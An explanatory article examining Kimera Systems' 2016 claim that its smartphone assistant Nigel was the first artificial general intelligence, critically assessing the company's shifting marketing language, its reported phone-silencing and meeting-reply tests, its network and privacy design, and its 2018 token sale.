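# Nigel: Kimera Systems' 2016 claim to have built the first artificial general intelligence

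## What Kimera Systems announced, and what "first AGI" meant

Nigel was a smartphone assistant program released in August 2016 by Kimera Systems, a small company in Portland, Oregon. Kimera presented it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Most experts at the time thought such a machine was years or decades away. According to Kimera, Nigel learned habits and context by observing how people used their phones, and could use what it learned on one device to help users on others. The company maintained its claim for about two years, though the wording changed, and by 2018 it was preparing to sell digital tokens to fund the next stage.

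### The launch

Kimera launched Nigel with a birthday party in downtown Portland on Friday 5 August 2016, where its co-founder and chief executive, Mounir Shita, switched the software on for a private beta, a trial with selected users. The technology news site GeekWire covered the event. The date is inferred from *A bot is born* (2016), a notice of GeekWire's story that Cosmic Log posted the following Tuesday. Kimera named the software after Nigel Deighton, one of its principal architects, who died in 2013. Deighton was a specialist in wireless technology and a former research vice president at the analyst firm Gartner.

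In the press release, which appeared in insideHPC's *Kimera Systems Delivers Nigel*, Kimera called the software "the world's first commercial human-like intelligence technology for connected devices". The company said the achievement came decades earlier than most experts had predicted, and gave an early example in which Nigel answered a text message unprompted during a meeting. It also said a public beta would follow "soon", and the beta came ten months later.

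"Commercial" described the intended market. In its funding announcement of 27 July 2016, Kimera Systems had said that it would not release Nigel as an app and wanted app developers and device makers to build the technology into their own products. The company named no customer in that announcement or in the launch release.

### What general intelligence would have required

The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). They contrasted it with narrow AI, which is built or trained for a particular kind of task. GeekWire's launch story illustrated the limits of narrow AI with Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which could beat masters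 at Go but could not order a pizza, and Apple's assistant Siri, which might order the pizza but was no good at Go. Researchers have never agreed on how general a system must be to count as AGI, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that the term was "a very good marketing slogan".

Still, a working definition existed in 2016. The AGI Society, the nonprofit behind the main AGI conference series, describes the aim as "general-purpose systems with intelligence comparable to that of the human mind". That wording comes from a 2022 copy of its website, but IIIM (2016), an Icelandic research institute, used very similar language when it reported on the society's conference a few weeks before Nigel's launch. Both emphasize the "versatility and wholeness" of intelligence.

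The society attaches no test or pass mark to "comparable", so a company has considerable latitude in using the word. Still, to qualify, Nigel would have had to make headway on tasks unrelated to running a phone, such as following a story or learning a card game. The four milestones that Kimera Systems (2017) published after ten months of private testing were all services that a phone performs for its owner, including silencing phones in cinemas and answering that meeting text.

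*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) later set a much stricter standard, requiring an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its thinking. It tests systems with the batteries that psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where only 100% counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system must therefore match the adult in every ability tested, so broad knowledge cannot make up for poor long-term memory. The models scored in 2025 failed to qualify for that reason.

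Kimera's stated goals for Nigel show how it would have done on the tests from Hendrycks and colleagues, which score reading and writing among other abilities. In June 2017, Kimera listed reading and writing "at an elementary school level" among the things it expected of Nigel over the next twelve months. In September 2017, in an interview for the BBC's *Nigel*, Shita gave the same goal as something for "this time next year". By the company's own account, Nigel in its second year could not yet read and write at that level.

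Less demanding standards do not help Nigel much, though it may seem unfair to judge a 2016 product by a 2025 standard. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a set of AGI levels in 2023. To reach the "emerging" level, a system only has to equal or slightly outperform an unskilled human, but it must do so across a wide range of nonphysical tasks.

An argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) might have helped Kimera most. The paper rejects most definitions of AGI, arguing that human thinking is not very general either. It favors definitions based on learning because they can be measured in an obvious way, by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Shita called Nigel "an exceptionally fast learner", and Kimera reported that it learned the cinema habit in three days. But that is only one task, and measuring adaptation would require learning times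 for a series of unrelated tasks.

Kimera also had its own definitions. On its 2012 crowdfunding page, it wrote that a strong AI (an older name for much the same idea as AGI) should be able to devise its own problems and look for solutions. By 2018 it had a "General Theory of Intelligence". In its white paper, which a blog reposted that July as *KIMERA has produced a series of videos*, Kimera defined intelligence as "the process of changing the composition of spacetime". On its face, almost any physical event does that, including a thermostat switching on the heating, so the definition can't distinguish an AGI from anything else. Elsewhere in the white paper, Kimera used the ordinary meaning, machines thinking "at, or beyond, human cognitive levels", which is what a buyer or journalist would have had in mind.

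### How the wording changed

In its press releases from the summer of 2016, Kimera never used the phrase "first AGI". It called Nigel an AGI technology and separately claimed to be first at something more limited, which was easier to defend. A reader who put the two claims together would infer that Kimera had built the first AGI, especially given the talk of beating the experts by decades.

The launch slogan described Nigel as first among *commercial* technologies, for *connected devices*, with intelligence that was *human-like*, which means resembling a person's in some respect but not necessarily equal to it. A fairly modest product could meet that description. The claim would also be hard to disprove, because Kimera did not say which respect it meant.

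On 24 August 2016 the company made a more specific claim. Kimera Systems' *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense via Observation* described Nigel as the "first commercially deployable" AI technology to watch what users do, grasp the context and work out common-sense actions from it. The claim was based on a single test, the one in the cinema. A critic could in principle check it by looking for an earlier product that did the same. A narrow system could also satisfy it completely, because learning when to silence a phone is one kind of task. Kimera promised "soon, complete comprehension" in the same release, so by its own description comprehension was not yet complete. The text reappeared in September as insideHPC's *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense Via Observation* (2016), with "a commercially deployable" in place of "the first commercially deployable", so the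 sentence no longer claimed that Nigel was first.

In June 2017 the company was even more cautious in places. Kimera put Nigel "at the baby stage", and Shita spoke of "evidence of general learning" and "early comprehension" in 33rd Square's *Kimera Systems Announces Game Changing Artificial General Intelligence Technology* (2017). Those descriptions could fit a promising but unfinished prototype. But Kimera also said in the June release that the beta "clearly" showed a technology that worked "without any domain restrictions", which is close to a claim of full generality.

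On 18 April 2018, Kimera Systems dropped the qualifiers and called itself "the world's first company to develop a working model of AGI" in *Kimera Develops Artificial General Intelligence Decades Ahead of Industry Expectations* (2018). This is by far the strongest of the dated claims. It covers research laboratories as well as products on the market, and it is false unless Nigel was an AGI under some reasonable definition. "Working model" might mean a small-scale prototype, but the promotional text for the token sale, reposted the same month as *When We Decentralize the World, Everything Changes* (2018), rules out that reading. It states that Kimera "has created the world's first Artificial General Intelligence", a technology that "can do virtually anything across any industry".

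The April release reports no new ability that would account for the stronger language. It does announce a coin offering for that summer.

### From 2005 to the token sale

Shita said he began his research in 2005. He had founded several other start-ups, including the mobile payments company PayWi and, according to nwinnovation's *Kimera Systems Launches AI Software* (2016), GoLife Mobile and Cybility. Gust's *Kimera Systems, Inc*, an investor profile, lists Kimera as founded in January 2012 with six employees. It describes Nigel as "the world's first strong artificial intelligence engine" and lists the company's stage as "Product In Development".

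In the autumn of 2012, Kimera asked for $225,000 on Kickstarter to build a "planetary neural network" and the Android software that would connect phones to it, according to 33rd Square's *Kimera Systems Looks To Make Your Android Device Very Smart* (2012). Engadget's *Kimera Systems wants your smartphone to think for you* covered the same appeal. It must date from October 2012 or earlier, because a blog post from that month, *A new plugin by Kimera Systems wants to hook your Android phone* (2012), lists Engadget as a source. The promotional video showed a phone that detected its owner walking into a restaurant, read the menu and suggested a meal. Kimera reported a very similar ability as one of Nigel's milestones in 2017.

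Deighton died in 2013. On 27 July 2016, nine days before the birthday party, Kimera announced that it had closed a round of angel funding, early money from private investors. Kimera gave no figure, but nwinnovation's *Kimera Systems Gets Funding For Artificial Intelligence Software* (2016) cited a regulatory filing that put the round at around $250,000. That is very little for such an ambitious project, though a low budget does not by itself show that the idea was wrong. The private beta began in August 2016, and in June 2017 Kimera opened the test to all Android devices. In the white paper, Kimera reported more than a thousand participants across two beta tests.

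Kimera sought much more money through an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created cryptocurrency tokens. According to the promotional post *Use of Kimera Token for Integrating Artificial General Intelligence*, Kimera planned to create two billion tokens, half of them for the offering, had already sold 7.9 million privately, and would start the offering in June 2018. In its white paper, Kimera treated the tokens as securities and proposed to raise up to $50 million in the public stage under Regulation A+, a set of US rules that lets smaller companies sell securities to ordinary investors. This required approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July a supporter wrote in *Kimera Systems* that the main sale had no date yet because the company was still waiting for approval, and that Nigel would launch globally in 2019.

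No filing or news report on the outcome of the public sale has surfaced. The company database Craft's entry, *Kimera Systems*, lists the business as closed, with total funding of $528,500. The entry in I amsterdam's start-up directory, also titled *Kimera Systems*, gives nearly the same total, with $70,000 in seed money, $460,000 from angel investors and nothing from tokens. The lack of token money is weak evidence that the public sale never took place, since neither database shows the private token sale either. The directory now describes Kimera.ai as a business that rents out AI photo booths for events, possibly an unrelated company using the old web address.

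### The 2010 date

Kimera wrote in the white paper that it had "created and successfully demonstrated a fully functional AGI solution back in 2010". This is hard to fit into the history above, because 2010 is two years before the company existed and six years before Nigel's "birth". The sentence appears in the blog repost, and a supporter's article, *Kimera AGI* (2018), also quotes it and places it on page 7 of the white paper.

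The supporter wrote the article because his wife had read the white paper and asked what had happened in the eight years since. He answered that 2010 was a proof of concept, comparable to the first unmanned spaceflight, and that Kimera then had to wait for cryptocurrency and other technology before it could release an AGI safely. He was writing to interest new investors, but part of his answer is reasonable. Inventors often have a laboratory prototype long before they have a product, and a "birth" in 2016 could mean the first contact with outside users.

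The explanation fits less well with what Kimera said between the 2010 demonstration and the 2016 launch. In November 2012, 33rd Square reported that the company was "going to create the first true strong artificial intelligence technology". Engadget described what the network was "theoretically capable" of and reported that Kimera needed money to start testing its vision. Neither article mentions an existing AGI, though a company that had built a fully functional one two years earlier would have had good reason to mention it on a Kickstarter page. The 2016 launch release also omits the 2010 demonstration, and its history goes straight from the start of research in 2005 to incorporation in 2012.

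The white paper also contradicts itself. In the notice to buyers, Kimera warned that the "existence of AGI cannot be proven without substantial further development". Most of the notice is cautious language of the kind that companies selling securities routinely add on their lawyers' advice, such as warnings about software bugs and falling prices. But this warning is about whether AGI, which Kimera said it had demonstrated in 2010, could yet be shown to exist.

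## Learning habits and context by watching phone users

Kimera said all of Nigel's abilities came from watching people use their phones. Of the four examples the company published in 2016 and 2017, it most emphasized silencing phones in cinemas.

### How Kimera said Nigel learned

Kimera described the process only in outline. A phone running Nigel collects what the company called "hard and soft sensor data". In the launch release carried by insideHPC, Kimera listed location, calendar and contact entries, time of day and "environments" among the things Nigel used. The software combines these into a picture of the user's context, meaning the facts that determine what a message or action means. For example, answering "Is everyone there?" requires knowing which meeting the sender has in mind and who was due to attend.

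Nigel then identifies what people regularly do in the same kind of place and starts doing it for them without being asked. Kimera called an action learned this way "common sense". Common sense usually also includes knowing why people silence their phones in a cinema and when to make an exception.

The fullest accounts of the mechanism come from supporters who wrote during the 2018 token sale, so they may not match the software exactly. *Nigel AGI* describes "subnets" that pair a cause with its possible effects. In the cinema, the cause is the phone's arrival and the possible effects are six actions: mute, dim, mute and dim, turn the volume up, turn the volume up and dim, or do nothing. Nigel calculates which pairing is most probable and, once its confidence is high enough, sends that "hypothesis" to the phone to carry out. *Nigel AGI* calls this subnet "fairly shallow".

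Another supporter's post, *KIMERA*, describes a man who turns off his bedroom light every night and then silences his phone. Eventually Nigel silences the phone whenever the light goes off. The post labels the light as the cause, but the man does both things because he has decided to go to sleep. If a power cut turned off the light at seven in the evening, Nigel would silence his phone just when he might need it. In *Kimera Systems*, a supporter likened the method to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of causation. Pearl's main point, though, is that observed correlations alone cannot establish what causes what.

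### The cinema test

Kimera Systems described the first test of Nigel's private beta in its release of 24 August 2016. To validate how Nigel learned, its engineers told users to go to the movies with Nigel on their phones. According to the release, Nigel identified cinemas as a type of location where people handle their phones the same way, and it began to dim screens and silence phones as people walked in.

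Ten months later Kimera Systems added that this had taken "only three days of observations", and that Nigel then silenced phones in cinemas anywhere in the world. The company's later account does not mention the dimming. According to the supporter's post *Kimera Systems*, the test took place at a cinema in Portland and used data on phone settings and location. The post places the worldwide silencing in a later test.

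Kimera did not publish the number of testers or visits, so "three days" doesn't show how much data Nigel needed. It also gave no error rate. The most useful figure would have been how often Nigel silenced a phone that its owner wanted on, because a program that silenced every phone everywhere would also silence every phone in a cinema. Kimera did not report a comparison group either, such as phones running a simple preset rule.

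Silencing phones remained Nigel's best-known achievement. In September 2017, the BBC called the software's achievements "limited so far" and named only the silenced phones. In May 2024, the episode notes for *206* (2024), an AI and You podcast interview with Shita, still mentioned his "prototype smartphone app" that had learned to silence itself in a movie theater. The podcast may have picked the most memorable example, but the interview would have been a natural place to mention a newer one.

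### The meeting, the menus and the dinner

The meeting reply seems more impressive at first. Kimera had put Nigel on the phones of everyone due at a meeting. One person was running late and texted a colleague, "Is everyone there?" The colleague had silenced his phone and missed the message. Nigel checked the location and calendar data and replied, "Everyone is here except you."

That is one exchange, and Kimera did not say how many other messages Nigel answered, how many it got wrong, or what it had observed that taught it to answer. A programmer could produce the same reply without any learning, using code that looks up the meeting, lists the people invited, removes those at the venue, and sends the sentence if only the sender is left. Understanding the question is harder, and one message can't show whether Nigel would have handled "Are we all in?" or "Did Anna make it?"

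The date of this example also shifted. In August 2016 Kimera put it under "early testing", and GeekWire called it an "early internal test". That fits Mohapatra's report in *Kimera closes angel funding, plans to scale its AGI technology* that Kimera had been demonstrating Nigel for more than a year before the beta. In June 2017, however, Kimera listed the reply among the milestones of the closed beta. Nigel may have given the same reply again with beta users, which would be evidence that the result could be repeated. But Kimera described the same question and answer as happening "on one occasion", so it was probably the same event.

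The menu example also predates the beta. The launch release describes a test at Super Mobility Week, a trade show in Las Vegas, where Nigel learned people's food preferences and sensitivities. When someone paused in front of a restaurant, their phone displayed a menu of only suitable dishes. Kimera did not give the year or the number of people or restaurants, and did not explain how Nigel learned what people ate.

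By June 2017 Kimera was describing a more ambitious version of Nigel. It would suggest one or two places for lunch instead of listing the 20 closest, and it would take into account that the user had skipped a morning run. Kimera described these features without reporting any test of them. The company also mentioned health and fitness goals "the user may have set", so users supplied some of the information themselves.

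Only one of the four milestones that Kimera credited to the beta had no counterpart in the releases of August 2016. In that one, a user out to dinner with his spouse rejected every call except the babysitter's. The next time the couple went out for dinner, Nigel silenced every call except the babysitter's, and Kimera concluded that Nigel had started to learn the concept of "a date".

The evidence here is one user at two dinners, with Nigel learning from the first and acting at the second. From the first dinner, Nigel might have learned many rules, such as letting only the babysitter through at restaurants, whenever the spouse was nearby, or after seven in the evening, or letting through whoever the user had answered last time. All of these predict the same behavior at the second dinner. They would predict different behavior at a business lunch or on an evening at home, but Kimera reported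 neither.

Phones could already do some of this without learning. *Very useful Free Android app you should download now* (2014) recommended an app called Agent, which detected when the user was driving, replied automatically to texts and calls, and could limit its replies to contacts the user selected. Agent's users had to choose those settings themselves, whereas Nigel was supposed to learn them from the user's behavior. An observer could not tell which method a phone used just from which calls got through.

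Two of the examples also resemble scenes from Kimera's 2012 crowdfunding pitch. Engadget described a phone that read menus and a friend's phone that would send word when she was running late. 33rd Square reported another early Kimera scenario, in which a phone warned its owner about a late bus and arranged a lift with a friend.

The resemblance shows that people at Kimera had chosen these uses years before any beta user switched Nigel on. That does not mean Kimera scripted the later results, since a company will naturally try to build what it has promised. But Shita said in June 2017 that an AGI "must learn to identify and solve problems on its own", and in these two cases Nigel did not identify the problem.

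### From silent phones to general intelligence

Kimera never set out a formal argument from the cinema test to AGI, but its releases imply one:

1. Nigel silenced phones in cinemas after observing people do it.
2. Kimera wrote no code for cinemas or for any other specific use.
3. The learning was fully unsupervised, so the answer came from Nigel and not from its makers.
4. Nigel could only have found the right action by comprehending the situation.
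5. The same method will work in any field, because nothing in it is about cinemas.
6. Nigel is therefore a general intelligence, if a young one.

Even if Nigel silenced the phones as described and the claim about code is literally true, Kimera could still have supplied much of the answer. A phone's coordinates don't show whether a building is a cinema. To apply a habit learned in Portland to every cinema in the world, Nigel needed another source that identified cinemas. Kimera did not name one, but the obvious candidate is a digital map on which people have already sorted places by type. Somebody also had to decide which phone settings Nigel could read and change. If the supporter's list of six effects is accurate, the software only had to match a type of place with one of six options.

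"Unsupervised" learning uses data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. Sending testers to the cinema does not in itself break that condition, because nobody is telling the software what to do there. But Kimera also gave the testers "some guidance" and did not say what it was. If the guidance included a reminder to silence their phones, the testers were giving the software the right answer. According to the supporter's account, the testers did "what they normally do", which would meet the condition, but that account dates from two years later and cites no source.

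Even without a reminder, a user who silences a phone gives the software an example of the right action to copy. Many researchers would call that learning from demonstration. Kimera later described Nigel's learning as "free from any human intervention whatsoever", which is wrong for this test because the engineers chose the cinema. People also charge their phones at night and check the weather at bus stops, and software that watches ordinary phone use has to find the few helpful habits among thousands of useless ones. The instruction to go to the movies greatly narrowed that search in advance.

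### A counting rule that does the same

A much simpler program could have produced the cinema result. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that testers silenced their phones on 34 of 40 visits to cinemas, and on 20 of 400 visits to other places:

- cinemas: 34 / 40 = 85%
- elsewhere: 20 / 400 = 5%

The program has a map that sorts places into types. For each type, it counts the visits and on how many of them the owner silenced the phone. Its one rule is that once a type has at least 20 visits and owners silenced their phones on more than half of them, the program silences every phone that enters a place of that type.

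Cinemas pass easily because, even with this small sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 71% to 93%, well above half. Fourteen testers going once a day would make 42 visits in three days, so the program could learn as fast as Nigel reportedly did. It would then silence phones in any cinema on the map.

It contains no code about cinemas either, so if all 20 of the silenced visits elsewhere had been to concert halls, and nobody had left a phone on in one, the program would start silencing phones there too. Owners left their phones on during 6 of the 40 cinema visits, and if they did so deliberately, the rule would be wrong for 15% of cinema visits.

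The counting program learns by observation, without use-specific code or labelled data, but nobody would say that it understands what a cinema is. The argument fails because taking the right action doesn't show understanding. Generality doesn't follow either, because the program can learn any habit that it can tally by type of place, but no others.

The cinema test, as Kimera reported it, would have had the same result whether Nigel was a counting program or something more sophisticated. The supporters' talk of probable pairings sounds like a description of a counting program, but they may have been simplifying, so it doesn't prove that Nigel was one.

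### Cases that would separate counting from understanding

A better test would use situations in which counting gives the wrong answer, or none. For example, suppose Nigel has never observed a funeral, and its user attends one in a hotel function room. The counting program would leave the phone on, because its tallies show that most people in hotels do. If software understood that people silence phones in cinemas because ringing disturbs others who are trying to listen, it could find the word "funeral" in the calendar and silence the phone.

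Or a parent at the cinema might be waiting for an urgent call about a sick child. Going by the tallies, the phone should be silent, but the parent does not want that. The information needed to make an exception might well be on the phone, in that afternoon's messages or the call log.

Kimera was in a good position to try something similar. By June 2017 it was reporting that Nigel silenced phones in cinemas and, separately, that it let a babysitter's calls through when a couple was at dinner. It also claimed that Nigel could "transfer learning from one domain to any another", meaning that it could apply what it had learned in one kind of situation to a different kind. The obvious experiment was to send the couple to a film and have the babysitter call. If her call got through without Nigel having observed the couple in a cinema before, that would have been modest evidence of transfer. In the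 June release, Kimera described the two habits one after the other and did not mention anyone combining them.

### What Kimera could reply

Kimera described Nigel as at the baby stage, and it could fairly argue that learning begins with counting, since infants also learn from repetition. But that argument turns its claim into a prediction about what Nigel would become, and the evidence for that would be progress on cases like the funeral.

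Kimera could also point to the range of behaviors, which is a better reply. A program that counts cinema visits does not answer text messages or read menus, and Kimera said a single algorithm did all of this. Counting explains the meeting message badly, since Kimera described no earlier meetings for Nigel to count. But a few lines of purpose-built code would explain it well, so the reply depends on Kimera's word that there was no such code. A record of what Nigel had observed before it sent that first answer would have helped settle the matter.

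As for the waiting parent, Shita told the BBC that everyone has "their own Nigel", which tries to figure out its user's goals. A personal Nigel might learn that one user always leaves her phone on, but separate tallies for each user would show that too. Those tallies would still fail the first time someone who usually silences their phone during films had a reason to expect a call.

Finally, Shita's objection to deep learning also applies to Nigel, which weakens any defense based on the difference between them. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI systems. In 2017 Shita told 33rd Square that it was only "pattern recognition", that he had "little to no hope" of it turning into AGI, and that Nigel used none of it. He added that he was open to being wrong. Nigel also recognizes a pattern when it notices that people silence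 their phones in cinemas.

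## A network that learns across devices

Kimera said that Nigel learned from its testers to silence phones in cinemas, and then did so anywhere in the world. What it learned on the testers' phones therefore had to reach people outside the test. Kimera said this happened through a network that pooled what Nigel learned while keeping each user's data private.

### The design in 2016

In the launch release carried by insideHPC, Kimera wrote that Nigel had no centralized "brain" or knowledge bank. It said Nigel learned through an "ever-growing neural network" with nodes on any type of connected device, and that its understanding of concepts would grow faster as more people used it. Kimera encrypted users' data and stored them in "personal clouds" under each user's control, which it said were private from one another and even from Kimera. Later that month, in its release about the cinema test,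 Kimera added that Nigel could easily scale to very large numbers of users because it used the computing power phones already had.

Spreading the work across users' phones would be an advantage, because each new user would add a processor as well as more work. But in June 2017 Kimera Systems wrote that it had improved Nigel's scalability to accommodate a much larger user base, so something other than the phones had probably been a bottleneck. It was most likely a server, though perhaps one unrelated to the learning, such as a sign-up system.

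Part of the claim about growth follows from ordinary statistics. The 40 invented cinema visits in the counting example gave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and 4,000 visits would cut it to about one point. More users also go to more kinds of places, so Nigel would have more habits to find. But the word "accelerates" suggests that each new habit would take fewer observations than the last. Kimera could have tested this by measuring how long Nigel took to learn a habit with ten, a hundred and a thousand users, but it published no such figures.

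### The three layers described in 2018

Kimera gave a fuller description during the token sale, which may reflect its plans more than the software of 2016. White-paper text reposted as *KIMERA* divides the system into three layers:

- On the device, "middleware" gathers sensor data and carries out actions. Kimera meant to start with apps, but manufacturers could build the software into a phone's operating system.
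- A personal agent receives all the data a person creates and keeps them under that person's control. Its code would be open source, and people could host it anywhere.
- An AGI node holds the core algorithm and does the general learning. Kimera planned to offer nodes to network operators, from AT&T and Comcast down to a neighborhood coffee shop.

Here the phone collects data and acts, while the learning happens on the node. NickGilman wrote in *Mounir Shita*, an unpublished draft for Wikipedia, that the node "acts as the brain" and devices and apps as its body parts. (Kimera's chief sales officer was Nicholas Gilman.) A system with many nodes would still have no *central* brain. But the same draft describes Kimera hosting the nodes at first, and in the white paper Kimera offered to host the agents too, until users moved them elsewhere.

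So for early users, both the learning and the personal data could have been on Kimera's own systems. Encryption can prevent a company from reading the data it stores. But an agent has to read the data to use it, and Kimera did not explain how it would run people's agents without being able to read their data too.

According to *Kimera AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) + Blockchain = The Future*, an enthusiast's post from May 2018, each node learns from the devices it encounters and shares the result, which becomes "knowledge" once more than half of the nodes accept it. This vote was supposed to make it hard to teach Nigel anything false. Kimera hoped to have tens of thousands of nodes within two or three years.

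A majority vote is a sensible defense against a few bad nodes, but not against an owner with most of the votes. That owner would have been Kimera at first, and later might have been a large telephone company. The white paper also offers node operators the "ability to bias the intelligence" on their own networks, which seems to conflict with the system's aim of preventing bias.

The vote doesn't fit the cinema story well either. In a large network, a habit that one node observed in Portland would not win a majority until half the other nodes had also observed it or had accepted it without observing it. The habit could spread worldwide at once if Kimera was running only one node, which seems likely for a small beta, but then the test involved no voting among nodes.

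### What had to pass between phones

Kimera promised that private information would never leave its owner's control, which is different from promising that it would never leave the phone. GeekWire's *KImera's Nigel is born* reported that Nigel checked the other attendees' location and calendar data to send the meeting reply. The latecomer learned from the reply where several colleagues were, and the colleague whose phone sent it had not seen the question.

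For more privacy, Nigel could query each attendee's agent about whether its owner was at the venue and receive only a yes or no, not the coordinates. A yes still reveals someone's location, but people might be happy to share that much with others in the same meeting. NickGilman wrote in the 2018 draft that each person would decide how much authority an agent had. Kimera mentioned no such permissions in its launch release, but the attendees may have agreed beforehand, since this was an internal test.

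Learning a general habit requires knowing only what people tend to do in a type of place, not where any particular person is. The 2018 accounts differ on whether Kimera would have limited itself to that. The May enthusiast wrote that personal data stay in a separate layer and that nodes share only what they have learned. But in *KIMERA DESIGNS A DECENTRALISED ARTIFICIAL GENERAL INTELLIGENCE*, a promoter wrote that participants would earn tokens "for sharing their sensor data". A phone's location is both sensor data and personal data. The two accounts are compatible if users share their readings only with their own agents, but then it is unclear how anyone else could check what the users were being paid for.

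### Federated learning

There was already a published method for part of this problem. Earlier in 2016, McMahan and colleagues at Google had introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their method trains one shared model on many phones without collecting the raw data, and it works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model, essentially a long list of numbers, to a sample of phones.
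2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, which changes the numbers.
3. Each phone sends back the changed numbers and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more data, and begins another round.

If phone *k* has *n_k* examples and returns the model *w_k*, the new model is the sum of (*n_k* / *n*) × *w_k* over all the phones in the round, where *n* is their total number of examples. Suppose one phone has 100 examples and returns 0.2 for a particular number in the model, while another has 300 examples and returns 0.6. The server calculates the new value as 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5, without needing to receive any of the 400 examples.

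Kimera used the same word in its launch release, writing that Shita had begun work on a "single-algorithm, federated approach" to AI in 2005. But "federated" can describe any system of semi-independent parts, and Kimera did not define it. The Google method uses a central server to coordinate training, and the paper used it to train deep neural networks, which Shita later said Nigel did not contain. So the word alone is poor evidence that Kimera had the same method, let alone had it first.

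Kimera could have applied the same idea much more simply. Each phone might have sent only a tally, such as three visits to cinemas and three times the phone was silenced. Adding up the tallies would have given Nigel the general habit without revealing anyone's route through the city.

But even a tally can reveal something very private about a phone's owner to whoever receives it, such as one visit to a fertility clinic. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. They left stronger protections for future work, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution, and cryptography that can reveal only the total to a server.

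Kimera did not publish what phones shared, how Nigel combined it, or how the company prevented leaks. The later talk of a majority vote partly explains how Nigel combined what phones shared. Encryption was the only technical safeguard in the launch release, and it does not prevent a leak like the one from the clinic, because the system has to decrypt a tally before learning from it.

### Habits for everyone and habits for one person

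Kimera's app had a "phase three" in which even new users received actions that Nigel had learned from the whole user base. This is the clearest case of learning across devices, because Nigel had no data on new users, so anything it did for them on the first day had to come from other people's behavior or from its programmers.

Silencing phones in cinemas suits this kind of sharing because most people want the same thing there and every phone has the setting. The babysitter rule is poorly suited to it, because one user's phone let a particular number through at dinner and that number is useless to anyone else. To share the habit, Nigel would have had to turn it into something like "let through whoever is looking after the children", and then identify that person for each new user. Kimera did not report such a result, which would have been far more impressive than the cinema one because it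 requires some grasp of why the first user took the call.

Shared habits also go wrong for people with unusual needs. The promoter's post gives the example of Amanda, who works at a cinema and turns her phone's volume *up* when she arrives. If Amanda were a new user in phase three, Nigel would presumably silence her phone on her first shift. *Nigel AGI* says the personal agent adapts general knowledge to each user, and Shita similarly remarked that everyone has their own Nigel, so Amanda's might eventually learn not to silence her phone. Kimera did not say how many corrections that would take, or whether one person's corrections would change the habit for everybody else.

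### From spacetime to an algorithm

Kimera said that a single algorithm, derived from physics, did all this learning. Shita told 33rd Square that in 2005 his team had decided the brain was "just one application of intelligence, not the definition", and had found its answers in "physics, quantum mechanics and spacetime". The result was the General Theory of Intelligence, which defines intelligence as "the process of changing the composition of spacetime".

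The 2018 Wikipedia draft gives the reasoning behind this definition. More intelligent creatures are better at achieving a variety of goals. A simple goal, such as moving a cup across a table, means in physical terms moving a collection of particles, which changes the composition of spacetime. Every other goal also requires particles to move, so Shita concluded that intelligence is the process of making such changes.

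The starting point is reasonable, and many definitions of intelligence refer to achieving goals. But even if achieving a goal always moves particles, the conclusion doesn't follow, because particles also move when no goal is achieved. A cat that knocks the cup off the table changes the composition of spacetime at least as much as a person who moves it carefully. The first step was about being *better* at achieving goals, but the definition mentions neither goals nor how well they are achieved.

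An algorithm also needs a rule for what to do next, and the promoter's post comes closest to supplying one. The promoter argues that if intelligence means changing spacetime, a machine that can predict such changes could be a powerful general intelligence. To predict them, it should learn causes and effects. According to the post, Nigel does this with a "Temporal Queue", which tags a situation as the cause and the person's reaction as the effect. When Jeff's phone detects that he has reached a cinema, Nigel records a cause, and when he then silences the phone, Nigel records an effect.

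This sequence hardly depends on the definition of intelligence in terms of spacetime. Engineers knew without it that predicting what will happen is useful for achieving goals. The only spacetime information Nigel uses in the example is the phone's location and the order of events, which any location-tracking app can record. The order of events is also a poor guide to causes, as the example of the bedroom light showed.

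The quantum mechanics also adds little. When Amanda turns her volume up, Nigel has two conflicting effects for the same cause, and the promoter wrote that it keeps them in "superposition". In physics, superposition means more than keeping several possibilities open. Each possible outcome has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex, and the square of its size gives the probability. If an outcome can come about in two ways, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, either way alone would give it a probability of 25%. Together, the amplitudes cancel, as ordinary probabilities cannot, and the probability is zero.

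The account of Nigel describes nothing that cancels out. If 19 visitors silence their phones and Amanda turns hers up, Nigel can store 95% for one effect and 5% for the other, as a weather forecaster might assign probabilities to rain and sunshine. The promoter may have left out some mathematics, but Kimera's own announcements do not include any. In April 2018, Kimera Systems named a "space-time expansion algorithm" that let Nigel apply anything it learned wherever it had value, but did not describe the algorithm's steps. The company promised to share the science and implementation in a webinar on 3 May. That July, a supporter's post, *Kimera Systems*, still offered only a "Cause:Effect Subnet Model", with no equations. *KIMERA*, a Russian-language pitch for the tokens, also contains no mathematics, although it calls the theory the "mathematical basis" of the algorithm.

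No published work shows how the algorithm follows from the definition. The cause-and-effect method might still have been useful, even if the theory behind it was bad. But in June 2017 Kimera said it expected Nigel to develop a "general understanding of cause and effect" over the next twelve months, so by the company's own account Nigel did not yet have the ability that its method was supposed to be built on.

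### "Neural network" and "no deep learning"

In August 2016 Kimera said Nigel learned through an "ever-growing neural network". Ten months later Shita told 33rd Square, "Our approach has no DL in it", meaning deep learning. Both statements can be true, because deep learning uses neural networks with many layers and a neural network can have just one or two.

Kimera more likely meant "neural network" as a metaphor. In an artificial neural network, a node is a small calculation inside a program, but Kimera's nodes could "extend to any type of connected device", which sounds like a network of phones and other gadgets. In 2012 the company had similarly described a "planetary neural network" that phones would connect to. If this reading is right, Kimera did not contradict itself, but its use of the term would mislead anyone who knew the usual technical meaning.

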